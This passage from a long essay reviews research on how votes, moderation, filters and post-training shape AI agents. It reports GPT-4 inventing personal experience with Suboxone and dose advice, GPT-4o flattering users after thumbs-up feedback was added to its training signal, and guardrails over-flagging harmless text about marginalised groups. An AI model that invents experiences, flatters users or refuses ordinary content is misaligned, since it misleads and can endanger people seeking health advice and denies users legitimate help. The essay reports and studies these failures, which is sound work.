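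GPT-4 then replied to 17,341 posts, and another model checked the replies against the norms. The replies usually followed the rules on anonymity (94%) and self-promotion (99%), but 35% gave prescriptive guidance, such as specific doses. About 40% did not offer the kind of support the poster wanted.

Some replies that seemed to follow the community's norms were the most worrying. About 30% of the replies appeared to share personal experience, including one in which GPT-4 claimed to have quit the medication Suboxone itself. Another recommended a lower dose based on an invented experience. The checking model sometimes misclassified phrases like "I understand" as personal experience, so the true share may be lower. When a person writes "I have been through this", it gives readers evidence, but an agent has no such experience to report. A developer who trains an agent on popular comments from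 such a forum may therefore teach it to lie, even if every comment was true when posted.

The study used a 2023 version of GPT-4, which the researchers hadn't trained on the forums' votes. They asked it for a reply suitable for the subreddit, which may have encouraged it to pose as a member. The study therefore doesn't show that training on votes causes such lies, but it does show that a developer can't simply copy a community's norms, because some norms assume that the writer is a person. GPT-4 was also too quick to follow the norm of validating people's feelings. It told someone who wanted to stop their medication that the wish was "completely valid" without mentioning the risks.

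### Whose comments reach Reddit Answers

Votes can also influence an agent after training, when it looks up what people have written. Reddit's AI search feature, Reddit Answers, retrieves posts and comments and combines them into one reply. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan, 2026) audited it with 10,000 questions based on real posts from 20 advice and support communities, submitting each question three times. This audit of retrieval shows what can happen when an agent relies on comments that are already popular.

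Within the threads that Reddit Answers used, the median comment it chose scored higher than 91% of the thread, compared with 45% for the median comment it left out. The chosen comments also appeared earlier, a median of 1.2 hours after the post, compared with 5.9 hours for those left out. Comments with a score of zero or less made up 5.1% of all comments but 0.5% of those chosen. Reddit Answers almost never chose comments that moderators had marked as official. In the radiator thread, it would probably choose the explanation and miss the fuller answer, which came two days later and got two votes.

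Style, as well as popularity, affected which comments appeared. Among comments of similar length, more formal ones were more likely to appear, and those that used the language of personal experience were less likely. Rewriting then removed most of the personal language that remained, with words such as "I" and "my" falling from 3.3% of the text in the quoted comments to 0.06% in the answers. This prevents the agent from claiming someone else's recovery as its own, but it can also hide that a piece of advice came from one person's experience.

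Voters in these communities also favoured formal comments over personal ones, unlike voters in the recovery forums. The two studies measured personal experience differently, one by counting words and the other by having experts read comments. But the contrast also fits Kumar and colleagues' argument that communities want different things. Readers of a tax forum may have little use for a story that would comfort someone in withdrawal.

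Goyal and colleagues can't tell whether Reddit Answers uses scores directly or selects for another quality that popular comments share, such as relevance to the question. Either way, the company can change what the system retrieves without retraining a model.

### Thumbs-up and flattery

Users also vote on agents' replies by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, which had made replies "overly supportive but disingenuous".

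OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the scores used in post-training combine several sources. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new source, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main source of scores, which had been limiting flattery, and that the thumbs ratings had probably made the problem worse.

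A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 from the main source and 0.5 from users' thumbs, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs count for 20% of the combined score, the honest reply wins 0.74 to 0.66. If they count for 40%, the flattering reply wins 0.72 to 0.68, even though the individual scores are the same.

OpenAI's tests before the release didn't catch the problem. Most of its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company trusted the users' response and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would add tests for flattery. The users in the trial could hardly have corrected the thumbs data, because they were expressing the same kind of preference.

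OpenAI changed several things at once and hasn't published an experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so we can't be sure they caused the flattery. The case still illustrates a weakness of private feedback. If someone on a forum flatters the tenant about the plan to replace a working radiator, a plumber can object and other readers can vote the reply down. In a private chat, only the person being flattered can vote, though that person also knows things no bystander does, including whether the advice worked.

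### Where votes are good evidence

None of these studies compared votes with experts' judgements of whether replies were accurate, so any conclusion about when to trust votes is tentative. Votes probably work best for questions like the tenant's, because many readers have bled a radiator, anyone who tries a wrong answer soon finds that it doesn't work, and the remedy is the same whoever suggests it. Even for these questions, a high score is better evidence that a reply is good than a low score is that it's bad, because a good reply may score badly if it comes late or gets an early downvote.

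Votes are much weaker evidence about drug doses, because most readers never learn what happened to the person who followed the advice. When someone posts in a crisis, readers may upvote a reply that moves them but doesn't help the person who posted. On political questions, votes mostly show what a community believes, which is useful for training an agent to describe that community's view but not to say who is right.

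Moderation is better evidence of what an agent should avoid, if the developer knows which rule the moderator applied. A reply removed for insulting the tenant is a useful example of what not to say, but a reply removed for lacking a required tag is not.

Researchers could test how far votes can be trusted by collecting pairs of replies to questions about repairs, medication, personal distress and politics. Specialists would judge the replies without seeing the votes, and the people who asked would later report whether the advice had helped. For politics, the specialists could check only the factual claims. With 400 pairs on each topic, researchers could usually estimate the rate of agreement between votes and specialists to within about five percentage points.

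Stack Exchange would be a good place to start, because the asker can accept an answer regardless of its score. *The Myopia of Crowds* (2016) reports that the median first answer there arrived after 2.77 hours and the median accepted one after 4.47 hours, so askers often accept a later answer. But an accepted answer may still be wrong, so the specialists would still be needed.

The researchers should also show half of the voters the replies in random order with the scores hidden. If these votes agreed with the specialists much more often than ordinary votes did, the main problem would be chance early votes and position on the page, and a forum could reduce it by hiding scores for the first day. If hiding scores made no difference and the votes still disagreed with the specialists, the problem would be what readers like or know. The researchers could then train copies of one model on equal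 numbers of pairs from ordinary votes, hidden-score votes, specialists and askers, and have new specialists and askers judge the models' replies.

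## Whose speech do the filters remove?

A filter that removes harmless posts by mistake does more damage if it keeps removing the same people's posts. Critics of filtering think this happens, but they often run three claims together:

- filters remove text about a group, such as gay people;
- filters remove text by members of the group;
- the finished agent serves members of the group worse.

Suppose a woman on the home-repair forum asks how to heat a hall for her gay brother's wedding, and a gay plumber replies with advice about the boiler. A blocklist containing "gay" would remove her question because it uses the word, but keep the plumber's reply because it doesn't. Neither decision shows whether an agent trained on the remaining text would give gay users worse answers.

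### Text about a group

C4's developers, whose dataset supplied the clean text for the 4chan experiment, removed every document containing any word on a blocklist of mostly sexual terms, originally made to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared versions of C4 with and without this step. The blocklist removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the text, because longer documents are more likely to contain a listed word.

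Dodge and colleagues sorted a sample of 100,000 removed documents by topic and found that only 31% were in largely sexual groups. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics. The blocklist was more likely to remove documents that mentioned a sexual orientation than those that mentioned a race or ethnicity. They read 50 documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and judged 22% and 36% of them, respectively, to be harmless, including several about same-sex marriage or dating. But most of the sample was sexual or offensive, so the blocklist often removed what its users wanted it to remove.

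Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, looked up the gender and origin of people named in web pages from Common Crawl's August 2024 snapshot, then measured how often seven filters removed mentions of them. The C4 blocklist removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. Three toxicity classifiers removed less than 1% of the mentions of any group. Quality classifiers removed far more, and removed mentions of men more often than mentions of women. A quality classifier that used pages linked from Reddit as its good examples removed 44.6% of the mentions of Western men and 33.1% of those of Western women.

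Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the blocklists and toxicity classifiers removed. Some of the difference between women and men therefore comes from filters removing pornography, as intended. Filtering would still leave a model with a smaller share of text about women.

### The 2026 audit

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues carried out a more detailed audit in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026). They took 102,727 English documents from the same snapshot and picked out sentences that mentioned a gender or a region of the world. They then applied four filters: the C4 blocklist, the Hatebase list of slurs, the toxicity classifier used for Dolma, and HateBERT, a classifier based on posts from banned Reddit communities. They also tested three guardrails, models that check users' requests and an agent's replies while the agent is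 running.

The table shows how often each system flagged sentences that mentioned transgender people, cisgender people (those who aren't transgender), women and men.

| System | Transgender | Cisgender | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 blocklist | 76.8% | 48.5% | 61.4% | 47.3% |
| Hatebase | 3.5% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Dolma classifier | 20.5% | 23.0% | 25.5% | 23.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
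| Llama-Guard (guardrail) | 38.1% | 21.5% | 30.1% | 19.4% |
| MD-Judge (guardrail) | 48.1% | 33.0% | 43.3% | 31.3% |
| Qwen3Guard (guardrail) | 68.3% | 43.6% | 56.5% | 42.1% |

Stranisci and colleagues conclude that all the filters and guardrails flag text about marginalised groups too often. But among the filters, only the C4 blocklist flagged text about transgender people more often than text about cisgender people. Hatebase flagged it less often, because it contains few slurs against transgender people. The guardrails behaved more like the blocklist, so a developer who uses the blocklist and a guardrail may remove text about transgender people before training and then stop the trained agent from discussing them.

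The largest differences were between regions. The C4 blocklist flagged 99.3% of the sentences that mentioned Central America, while the Dolma classifier flagged 8.1%. A region needed only 50 sentences to be included, so the 99.3% figure may come from a few very similar pages, such as adverts.

The blocklist's rates are also surprisingly high, since it had removed only a few per cent of the mentions of named people in the same snapshot. Stranisci and colleagues probably calculated the rates differently. According to their description, the comparison covers only the 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had flagged. If so, 76.8% is the share of the sentences about transgender people in that set that the blocklist flagged, not the chance that it will flag any sentence about a transgender person.

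Suppose, for example, that the four filters together flag 50 of every 1,000 sentences about transgender people and the same proportion of sentences about cisgender people. If the blocklist accounts for 38 of the 50 flagged sentences about transgender people and 24 of the 50 about cisgender people, its shares are 76% and 48%. A developer who used all four filters would still lose 5% of the sentences about each group.

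The team may not have calculated the rates this way. If every sentence had been flagged by at least one of the four filters, their rates for cisgender people would add up to at least 100%, but they add up to 77.3%. A developer therefore can't use the figures to work out how much text about transgender people the filters would remove.

### What the annotators would have kept

Stranisci and colleagues also had two people judge 500 of the sentences. The annotators would have kept 88.5% of those flagged by filters and 91.3% of those flagged by guardrails. They kept 76 sentences for their practical information, including one, flagged by the Dolma classifier, about how to examine a wart. They kept another 54 for their political viewpoint and 37 because they represented a group.

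This is good evidence that filters remove text that reasonable people would keep, but the exact percentages mean little. Both annotators were linguistics undergraduates interning on the project. They agreed on 85% of the sentences, but they usually chose to keep a sentence, so they would often have agreed by chance. Their kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement. The team also chose many sentences because the filters and guardrails disagreed on them, so the sample doesn't represent everything the filters flagged.

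The annotators saw single sentences, while a developer using the C4 rule removes whole documents. A harmless sentence may come from a pornographic page, and an alarming one from a medical guide. The annotators also had to consider the harm of removing a text, which may have made them more lenient. Because removing escort adverts could make sex workers less visible, they sometimes kept ones that many developers would remove as spam.

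Finally, the audit measures who is mentioned in a text, not who wrote it. It counts a hostile article about transgender people as a mention of them, but not a transgender plumber's advice on boilers, so it can't show whether filters remove what transgender people write.

### Text by members of a group

Web pages rarely state who wrote them, so researchers have to use clues such as dialect, location or what people say about themselves. Dodge and colleagues used a model trained on 60 million tweets to estimate whether the dialect of a text is African American English, Hispanic-aligned English, White-aligned English or some other variety. African American English, which many Black Americans speak, has its own consistent grammar. The C4 blocklist removed 42% of the documents that the model classified as African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2%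 of those in White-aligned English.

Quality classifiers can favour some writers over others even when the text contains no profanity. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the quality classifier that OpenAI had used for GPT-3, using Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit as examples of good text. They tested it on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. Articles from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher on average.

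The individual effects were small. After adjusting for the other factors, articles from a completely rural county scored about 7 points lower on a 0-to-100 scale than those from a completely urban one. Doubling local home values raised the score by 1 point. Together, the factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

Topic and style mattered more. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling the length raised it by 9. Conversational text would probably score low, since people tend to write short messages and talk about themselves. The classifier also gave similar scores to reliable and unreliable news sites, so favoring professional-sounding prose didn't help select accurate text.

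In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied a much wider range of writers. They collected 10.3 million websites with a page describing their creator and applied ten filters, some for quality and some for recognising English. Using the rebuilt GPT-3 classifier to discard the lowest-scoring tenth of the pages would remove a third of those by home inspectors. Writers in less prestigious occupations generally scored lower, though the relationship was weak.

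Several filters also gave low scores to pages from Asia. One was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of these pages mixed English with another language, and others contained names that the filter wrongly classified as foreign words. When the team compared pages on similar topics, the difference remained for the filters that recognise English.

Other results don't fit the idea that filters simply favour the powerful. Lucy and colleagues expected companies' professionally edited pages to score higher than individuals' pages, but almost every filter gave individuals' pages higher scores, even on the same topic. They also found no clear relationship between a country's wealth and the scores of its pages.

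### Sixteen filters and African American English

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, tested 16 automated filters on web pages in African American English, which they call African American Language. They selected pages that the model used by Dodge and colleagues had classified as African American English with at least 80% confidence, along with an equal number in White-aligned English. Thirteen of the filters scored the African American English pages lower. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as an example of good text, so a formal reference collection doesn't always produce the bias that critics expect.

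The team then compared 11,787 passages from interviews with native speakers, 10,000 hip-hop lyrics and 50,000 tweets. Eleven filters favoured the interviews over the other sources, and 12 favoured tweets over lyrics. Filters therefore seem to favour everyday speech over the kinds of African American English that are common online. But developers rarely find interview transcripts on the web.

The size of the bias is uncertain. Deas and colleagues compared average scores without setting thresholds, so they don't show how many more pages a developer would remove. The African American English pages were also about a third shorter than the others, and many quality classifiers favour long texts.

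More seriously, the model often labels other text as African American English. Three native speakers read a sample of C4 texts that it had classified as African American English. They found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the texts where the model was 50% to 60% confident, but in only 23.0% of those where it was more than 90% confident. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The test of the 16 filters relied on the model's most confident classifications, so many of the pages may not have been in African American English.

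The readers thought that native speakers were unlikely to have written 51% of the C4 texts with genuine features of African American English. Some came from companies imitating the dialect on social media. At least 12% of the supposed African American English documents in C4 shared phrases with hip-hop lyrics.

Most studies suggest that filters remove more African American English, but these errors make it hard to say how much more. The pages a blocklist removes may contain explicit lyrics rather than ordinary conversation between the dialect's speakers. The evidence for a modest bias towards urban and wealthier places is more reliable because Gururangan and colleagues knew where each school was, though their results may not apply to social media.

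### How filtering reduces a group's share

A filter can greatly reduce a group's share of the training data while keeping some of its posts. Suppose a group writes 10% of a million posts, and a strict quality filter keeps 3% of the group's posts and 10% of everyone else's. It keeps 3,000 of the group's 100,000 posts and 90,000 of the other 900,000. The group's share falls from 10% to 3.2%.

In general, if s is the group's original share, k the fraction of its posts that the filter keeps and m the fraction of other people's posts that it keeps, then

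new share = s × k / (s × k + (1 − s) × m)

A second filter with the same preferences would keep 90 of the group's posts and 9,000 of the others, so the group's share would be just under 1%. In practice, the second filter might be less biased against the 3,000 posts that passed the first, because they probably resemble other people's writing more than the rest of the group's posts do.

A group's share of the training data depends on which posts the filter keeps, so a large difference in removal rates can have a small effect. If the group wrote 10% of the original posts, and a lenient filter removes 10% of those and 3% of everyone else's, the group's share falls only to 9.3%, even though the filter removes its posts more than three times as often.

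C4's blocklist removed text presumed to be African American English almost seven times as often as White-aligned English, but this lowered the dialect's share of documents by less than half. Deas and colleagues estimate that share at 0.11% without the blocklist and 0.07% with it. The dialect was already very rare before the blocklist was applied, perhaps because its speakers use it more often in conversation and on social media than on web pages.

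A developer could restore the group's 10% share in the first example by training on each of its remaining posts about 3.3 times. This wouldn't restore the variety of the 97,000 posts that the filter removed. An agent might be trained on the dialect often enough but learn only the version that the filter scores highest.

### Does the finished agent serve the group worse?

Dodge and colleagues wrote that removing text by and about minorities would directly cause models to perform poorly for them, but they didn't train any models to test this. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, did measure how models behaved. They took GPT-2 and tried four ways to make it less toxic:

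- training it further on non-toxic comments;
- using a toxicity classifier to adjust its internal activity as it wrote;
- combining its predictions with those of a smaller model;
- having it write ten continuations and choosing the least toxic.

They then measured perplexity on non-toxic tweets. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the average penalty for predicting the next word, so higher perplexity means worse predictions. When the team adjusted the model's internal activity, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on White-aligned English and 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities. Before any treatment, perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English. The method that used a smaller model raised that ratio to almost 400 at its strongest setting.

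Crowd workers compared the models' continuations of 100 unfinished tweets with those of the original GPT-2. All four methods reduced toxicity, but they harmed the quality of the continuations more when the tweet was in African American English. The models were particularly likely to change the subject.

Xu and colleagues blame the data used to teach the models what counts as toxic. Crowd workers who don't know African American English may mistake it for abuse. Real abuse also often targets minorities, so a classifier can learn to associate the names of those groups with toxicity. In one case they mention, Microsoft's chatbot Zo could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

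The study shows that attempts to make a model less toxic can make it serve some people worse. A developer who uses the same labels to filter pretraining data could introduce the same bias, but none of the four methods filters pretraining data, so the study does not show that removing these people's text before pretraining has this effect. The model, GPT-2, also dates from 2019.

Newer models still treat dialects unequally. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) compares texts with the same meaning in different varieties of English. Models identified the texts as equivalent in meaning but processed them differently at every stage. During training, a text and its dialect version changed a model's parameters less similarly than two unrelated texts in standard English did. Some scoring models used in post-training gave lower scores to reasoning written in dialect, though this varied by model and task. Biased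 filtering could contribute to these differences, but so could the scarcity of dialect text on the web or the preferences of the people who rate replies.

An agent can also understand a dialect without using it. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, cite research in which GPT models answered speakers of various dialects in standard American English. This isn't necessarily worse service. Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in standard English. A better test of service is whether the agent understands a question equally well in a dialect and in standard English, and gives equally useful advice.

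Researchers could test the blocklist's effect directly, since the versions of C4 with and without it are both public. They could train several models on equal amounts of text from each version, give them the same post-training, and ask them the same questions in different dialects, including questions about the groups that the blocklist affects. The difference might be hard to detect for African American English, because even the version without the blocklist contains so little of it. The researchers could add a third version with much more writing by native speakers of the dialect. If that helped and removing the blocklist didn't, developers would do better to look for new sources than to loosen their filters.

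### Abuse can also drive people away

Supporters of filtering reply that abuse, too, silences minorities, because harassment drives people off platforms, as Bender and colleagues pointed out. An agent that learns to repeat the abuse may drive away the same people.

The studies that criticise filters offer some support for this. Xu and colleagues note that many toxic comments target marginalised groups. Native speakers working with Deas and colleagues also found a higher proportion of inappropriate and stereotyping texts in C4 without the blocklist than with it. But they rarely agreed on which texts contained stereotypes, so this result is weak. The blocklist also missed many of these texts, and the speakers judged 28.9% of the texts with features of the dialect inappropriate for an agent to write.

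A developer's filter can't bring back people who have left a forum. Only the forum can do that, by moderating abuse when it appears. Filtering may help members of a minority who later use the agent by making it less likely to insult them, but it may also make the agent worse at understanding them. None of these studies compared the two effects, so the reply is a good reason to keep looking for abuse, but not to remove a harmless post about someone's wedding.

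### Proposed repairs

The simplest proposal, from Dodge and colleagues, is to stop using blocklists on web text. A developer could instead use a classifier that considers the whole sentence, which should remove fewer medical and legal pages but may still be biased against a dialect. Xu and colleagues suggest improving the labels, for instance by changing how people annotate comments, though this can cost more. They also note that methods for training fair classifiers on biased labels are still far from perfect.

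Developers could also filter less, which Mohri and colleagues found can even help large models predict text. This would do the most to include groups that write a lot but have many of their posts filtered out. It would do little for African American English, which makes up only about 0.18% of documents even in RedPajama-v2, a dataset with relatively little filtering.

A developer could also set a separate threshold for each dialect, so that the filter keeps the same proportion of posts in each. In the worked example, the developer would lower the group's threshold until the filter kept 10% of its posts. This requires a reliable way to recognise the dialect, and Deas and colleagues found that a widely used model doesn't provide one. Trying to identify the writers instead would invade their privacy. A lower threshold could also let in more real abuse written in the dialect.

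Stranisci and colleagues want developers to publish how often their filters flag text about different groups. This would take little extra work, since the developer has already run the filters. The Dolma team has tested its toxicity classifier on several dialects, but few others report such checks. To be useful, the figures should include the share of all text about each group that the filter removes, and people who know the group should check a random sample of the removals.

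Gururangan and colleagues recommend collecting text from people and genres that the usual sources leave out. This is probably the best remedy when a group's writing is rare online. Deas and colleagues want speakers of African American English to help choose the sources, partly because collecting more of their text without consent could expose private information or spread caricatures. Lucy and colleagues point out that some writers may be glad a filter removed their pages, because they never agreed to let anyone train a model on their writing.

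## Does curation make agents alike?

A developer who finds more writing by a missing group can't be sure that the finished agent will draw on it, because a model can learn many ways to answer a question and still give almost the same answer every time. Critics of curation also worry that if developers choose the same sources and borrow each other's filters, people may get the same replies whichever agent they use.

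### Measuring variety

One agent can repeat itself, and several agents can resemble each other. The same measure works for both. Ask a question many times, sort the answers into kinds, and let p_i be the share of answers that are of kind i. The entropy of these shares is

H = −Σ p_i × ln(p_i)

and the effective number of answers is exp(H). This is the number of equally common answers that would have the same entropy. Four answers with 25% each give 4. If the shares are 85%, 5%, 5% and 5%, the effective number is only about 1.8, because three of the answers seldom appear.

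Suppose that the tenant asks four agents for a joke about radiators, many times each.

| Case | Effective number for each agent | Effective number for all four together |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent always tells its own joke | 1 | 4 |
| All the agents choose evenly among the same four jokes | 4 | 4 |
| All the agents always tell the same joke | 1 | 1 |

In the first case, a tenant who always uses the same agent hears the same joke every time, even though the four agents together are as varied as in the second case. Researchers therefore need both figures.

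Sorting one-word answers is easy, but someone has to decide whether two longer replies express the same idea. Many researchers avoid this step by using a sentence encoder to measure how close the replies are in meaning. The usual measure, cosine similarity, is 1 for identical replies and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

### How alike are the agents?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended questions from WildChat to more than 70 models. Each model answered each question 50 times, with settings that allow plenty of randomness. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's replies to a question was above 0.8. Different models also gave similar replies, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case, and two models from the Qwen family wrote exactly the same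 motto for a self-help page.

Whether a similarity of 0.8 is high depends on the comparison. For reference, Jiang and colleagues gave the similarity between replies to *different* questions, which was only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two replies to the same question share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Among pairs of replies that answered the same question with different ideas, they found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8.

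Some of the effect remains under this stricter comparison. In the original study, 61% of all pairs of replies to the same question scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to add variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. The models repeat ideas, but much of the similarity that Jiang and colleagues measured comes from answering the same question.

The two teams also disagree about the best-known example. Jiang and colleagues plotted 25 models' metaphors about time by meaning and saw two groups, one about a river and one about a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the metaphors in 2,150 of the original replies. The river appeared in 90.2% of them and weaving in only 3.3%, so there was one dominant answer and many rare ones. They also collected 750 replies from 15 newer models. Among the 617 with a single metaphor, 85.1% used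 the river and the effective number was 1.86, close to that of the example with shares of 85%, 5%, 5% and 5%. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested.

People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may be copying a human habit. Neither team compared the models' answers with people's. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of them.

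In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) compares models with people. He asked 105 models to name one example from each of 95 categories, such as a tree or a tool, and also to "Pick a word." Each model answered each prompt up to eight times. Oak made up 95% of the trees and hammer 95% of the tools. For 28 of the 96 prompts, a single answer made up at least 80% of responses. When asked for any English word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

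For 20 of the categories, Parikh compared the models' answers with the first answers American students gave in a survey from around 2004. On average, the most common answer in a category made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. Only 31% of the students named an oak. Orange was the first fruit named by 14% of the students, but the models named it in 3 of 828 answers. In 14 categories with complete human data, Parikh also counted each model's most frequent answer as one vote. By this count, the effective number of answers was 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for the students.

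The students had to list as many examples as they could, while the models had to give just one. But the students were young Americans, and a broader group of people would probably have given even more varied answers. The one-word limit doesn't explain the result for trees, because oak led just as often when the models could answer at any length. The larger limitation is that naming a tree is very different from holding a conversation, so agents that all name the oak might still comfort a friend in different ways.

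Word frequency alone doesn't explain the models' answers. If the models had chosen among the answers in proportion to how common each word is, the top answer would have taken 12% on average, not 63%. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but the models named it in only 4 of 828 answers. But word counts don't show how often people write about potatoes *as an example of a vegetable*, so carrots could still be the more common example in the training text.

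### What post-training removes

Some models in the census gave much more varied answers than others. Heavily post-trained assistants from large companies were usually the most alike, while lightly post-trained models and those tuned to play characters were the least alike. Two DeepSeek releases share the same base model, yet one gave the same answer all eight times in 35 categories and the other did so in only 7. Later training must have caused most of this difference.

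In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tracked the loss of diversity stage by stage in 13 versions of Olmo 3 with seven billion parameters, all trained from the same pretrained model. Each version gave 16 replies to every request in 15 tasks, including summaries, programming, stories and questions about values. They used four measures of variety in wording, meaning and logic. One was a form of the effective number that also accounts for how similar the replies are.

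Two of the versions, Think and Instruct, went through the same kinds of post-training with different data. The example replies for Think came from two other models and included long reasoning, while those for Instruct came from more sources and left the reasoning out. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, a program rewarded replies that passed a check, such as correctly answering a mathematics problem. The table shows how each stage changed the variety of meanings, as a percentage of the pretrained model's variety.

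| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Example replies | −62 | −38 |
| Preference data | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Variety left | 38% | 34% |

Think lost most of its variety while being trained on example replies, and Instruct lost much more than Think did during training on preference data. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the make-up of the data affects when and how sharply variety falls, but not its final level. They recommend taking example replies from more than one or two models. However, their results don't isolate the effect of the number of sources, because Instruct started from a version of Think already trained on example replies, and the two sets of examples differed in content as well as origin.

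Other versions skipped the example replies and preference data and went straight to reinforcement learning. They kept 93% of the variety on average but were far less useful, solving 50% to 61% of school mathematics problems compared with 93% for Think.

An agent may repeat the same ideas in varied wording. When the models wrote stories, Think's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The effective number of stories fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. Yet a language model that compared the stories preferred Think's and Instruct's to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time. A user who reads only one story therefore gets a better one, but a teacher whose whole class uses the agent may get 30 stories with the same plot.

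Preference data can narrow replies because many scoring models assume that one reply is better, even when people like both. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 replies. Scoring models matched the average ratings less closely when the replies were similar in quality or people disagreed about them. Training an agent with such a model may therefore push the agent towards one of several replies that people like equally.

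Parikh also found the largest change at the example-reply stage. He tested a version of Olmo with 32 billion parameters and counted how often it gave the most common answer in the census. The share was 23% after pretraining, 54% after example replies and 57% at the end. Part of the first increase came from learning to answer the question at all. The pretrained models' internal probabilities already ranked the most common answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with the 17% expected by chance with about six candidates in each. Pretraining may therefore influence which answer the agents share, and post-training may influence how consistently they give it.

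In both Olmo datasets, other models wrote many of the example replies. A developer might preserve more variety by using posts from thousands of people, but neither study tested this. Human sources can also be narrow. At OpenAssistant, a few active volunteers wrote much of the data.

### Which ideas disappear

A single figure for variety doesn't show which topics an agent has stopped mentioning. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) tracked the topics that models mentioned when asked for the best solution to climate change. They compared pretrained and post-trained models from eight families, using 64 wordings of the question, collected 50 replies to each wording, and sorted the solutions into 48 topics.

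Post-trained models mentioned renewable energy far more often than pretrained models. For the larger post-trained models, the odds of mentioning it were about 45 times those for the smaller pretrained models, enough to raise a 5% chance to about 70%. Post-trained models were less likely to mention political and social change, alternative economic systems or nuclear power. Four commercial models mostly followed the same pattern but mentioned nuclear power much more often.

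The team found similar changes in answers about poverty and homelessness. Post-training raised the odds of mentioning universal basic income about 27-fold and cut the odds of mentioning reforms to how landlords operate by a factor of about 22. A tenant who asks how to make housing affordable may therefore hear much more about basic income than about landlords.

The wording of the questions probably explains some of the narrowing. Some questions asked for one solution in a single sentence, and post-trained models are better at following such instructions. A pretrained model that rambles will touch on more topics. But brevity alone can't explain why models from different families covered similar topics in their short answers.

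Peter and colleagues also tested ClimateGPT, a model specialised in climate questions. It kept more of the pretrained models' variety but still tended to leave out alternative economic systems. The researchers suggest using a range of specialised models to preserve more perspectives. Results from one specialised model are weak evidence for that, and the developers' choice of climate texts is itself a form of curation.

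### Do pretraining filters matter too?

The Olmo versions shared the same pretrained model but ended up with very different amounts of variety, so post-training can remove most of the variety without any change to the pretraining filters. The filters may also reduce variety, since they can narrow the range of text the model learns from.

*CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorted 50 million documents from each of several datasets into 26 broad topics and 105 finer ones. It reports entropy (H) in bits, so the effective number of topics is 2^H.

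| Dataset | Effective number of broad topics | Effective number of finer topics |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 21.7 | 60.4 |
| DCLM | 19.8 | 69.6 |
| Dolma 3 | 17.0 | 65.5 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 13.3 | 44.5 |

FineWeb-Edu, which selects educational pages, is much narrower than Common Crawl, with 48.2% of its documents in its three largest topics. The DCLM filter, which favours pages resembling popular explanations on Reddit, has a much smaller effect. It slightly reduces the spread across broad topics but increases it across finer ones, perhaps by removing huge numbers of similar pages. Whether a filter narrows the text therefore depends on what it selects and how finely the topics are divided. Topic counts also don't measure other losses, such as when a filter removes a dialect from pages on every topic.

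A narrower selection can affect what a model learns. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* compares the DCLM filter with a method that chooses documents unlike those already selected. The researchers trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens of web text. The model trained on the more varied pages predicted computer code best, needing 2.56 bits per byte, compared with 2.67 for the one trained on filtered pages and 2.73 for one trained on randomly chosen pages. The gap between the first two shrank but remained when code made up 30% of the training data. But the model trained on filtered pages scored higher on general language tests.

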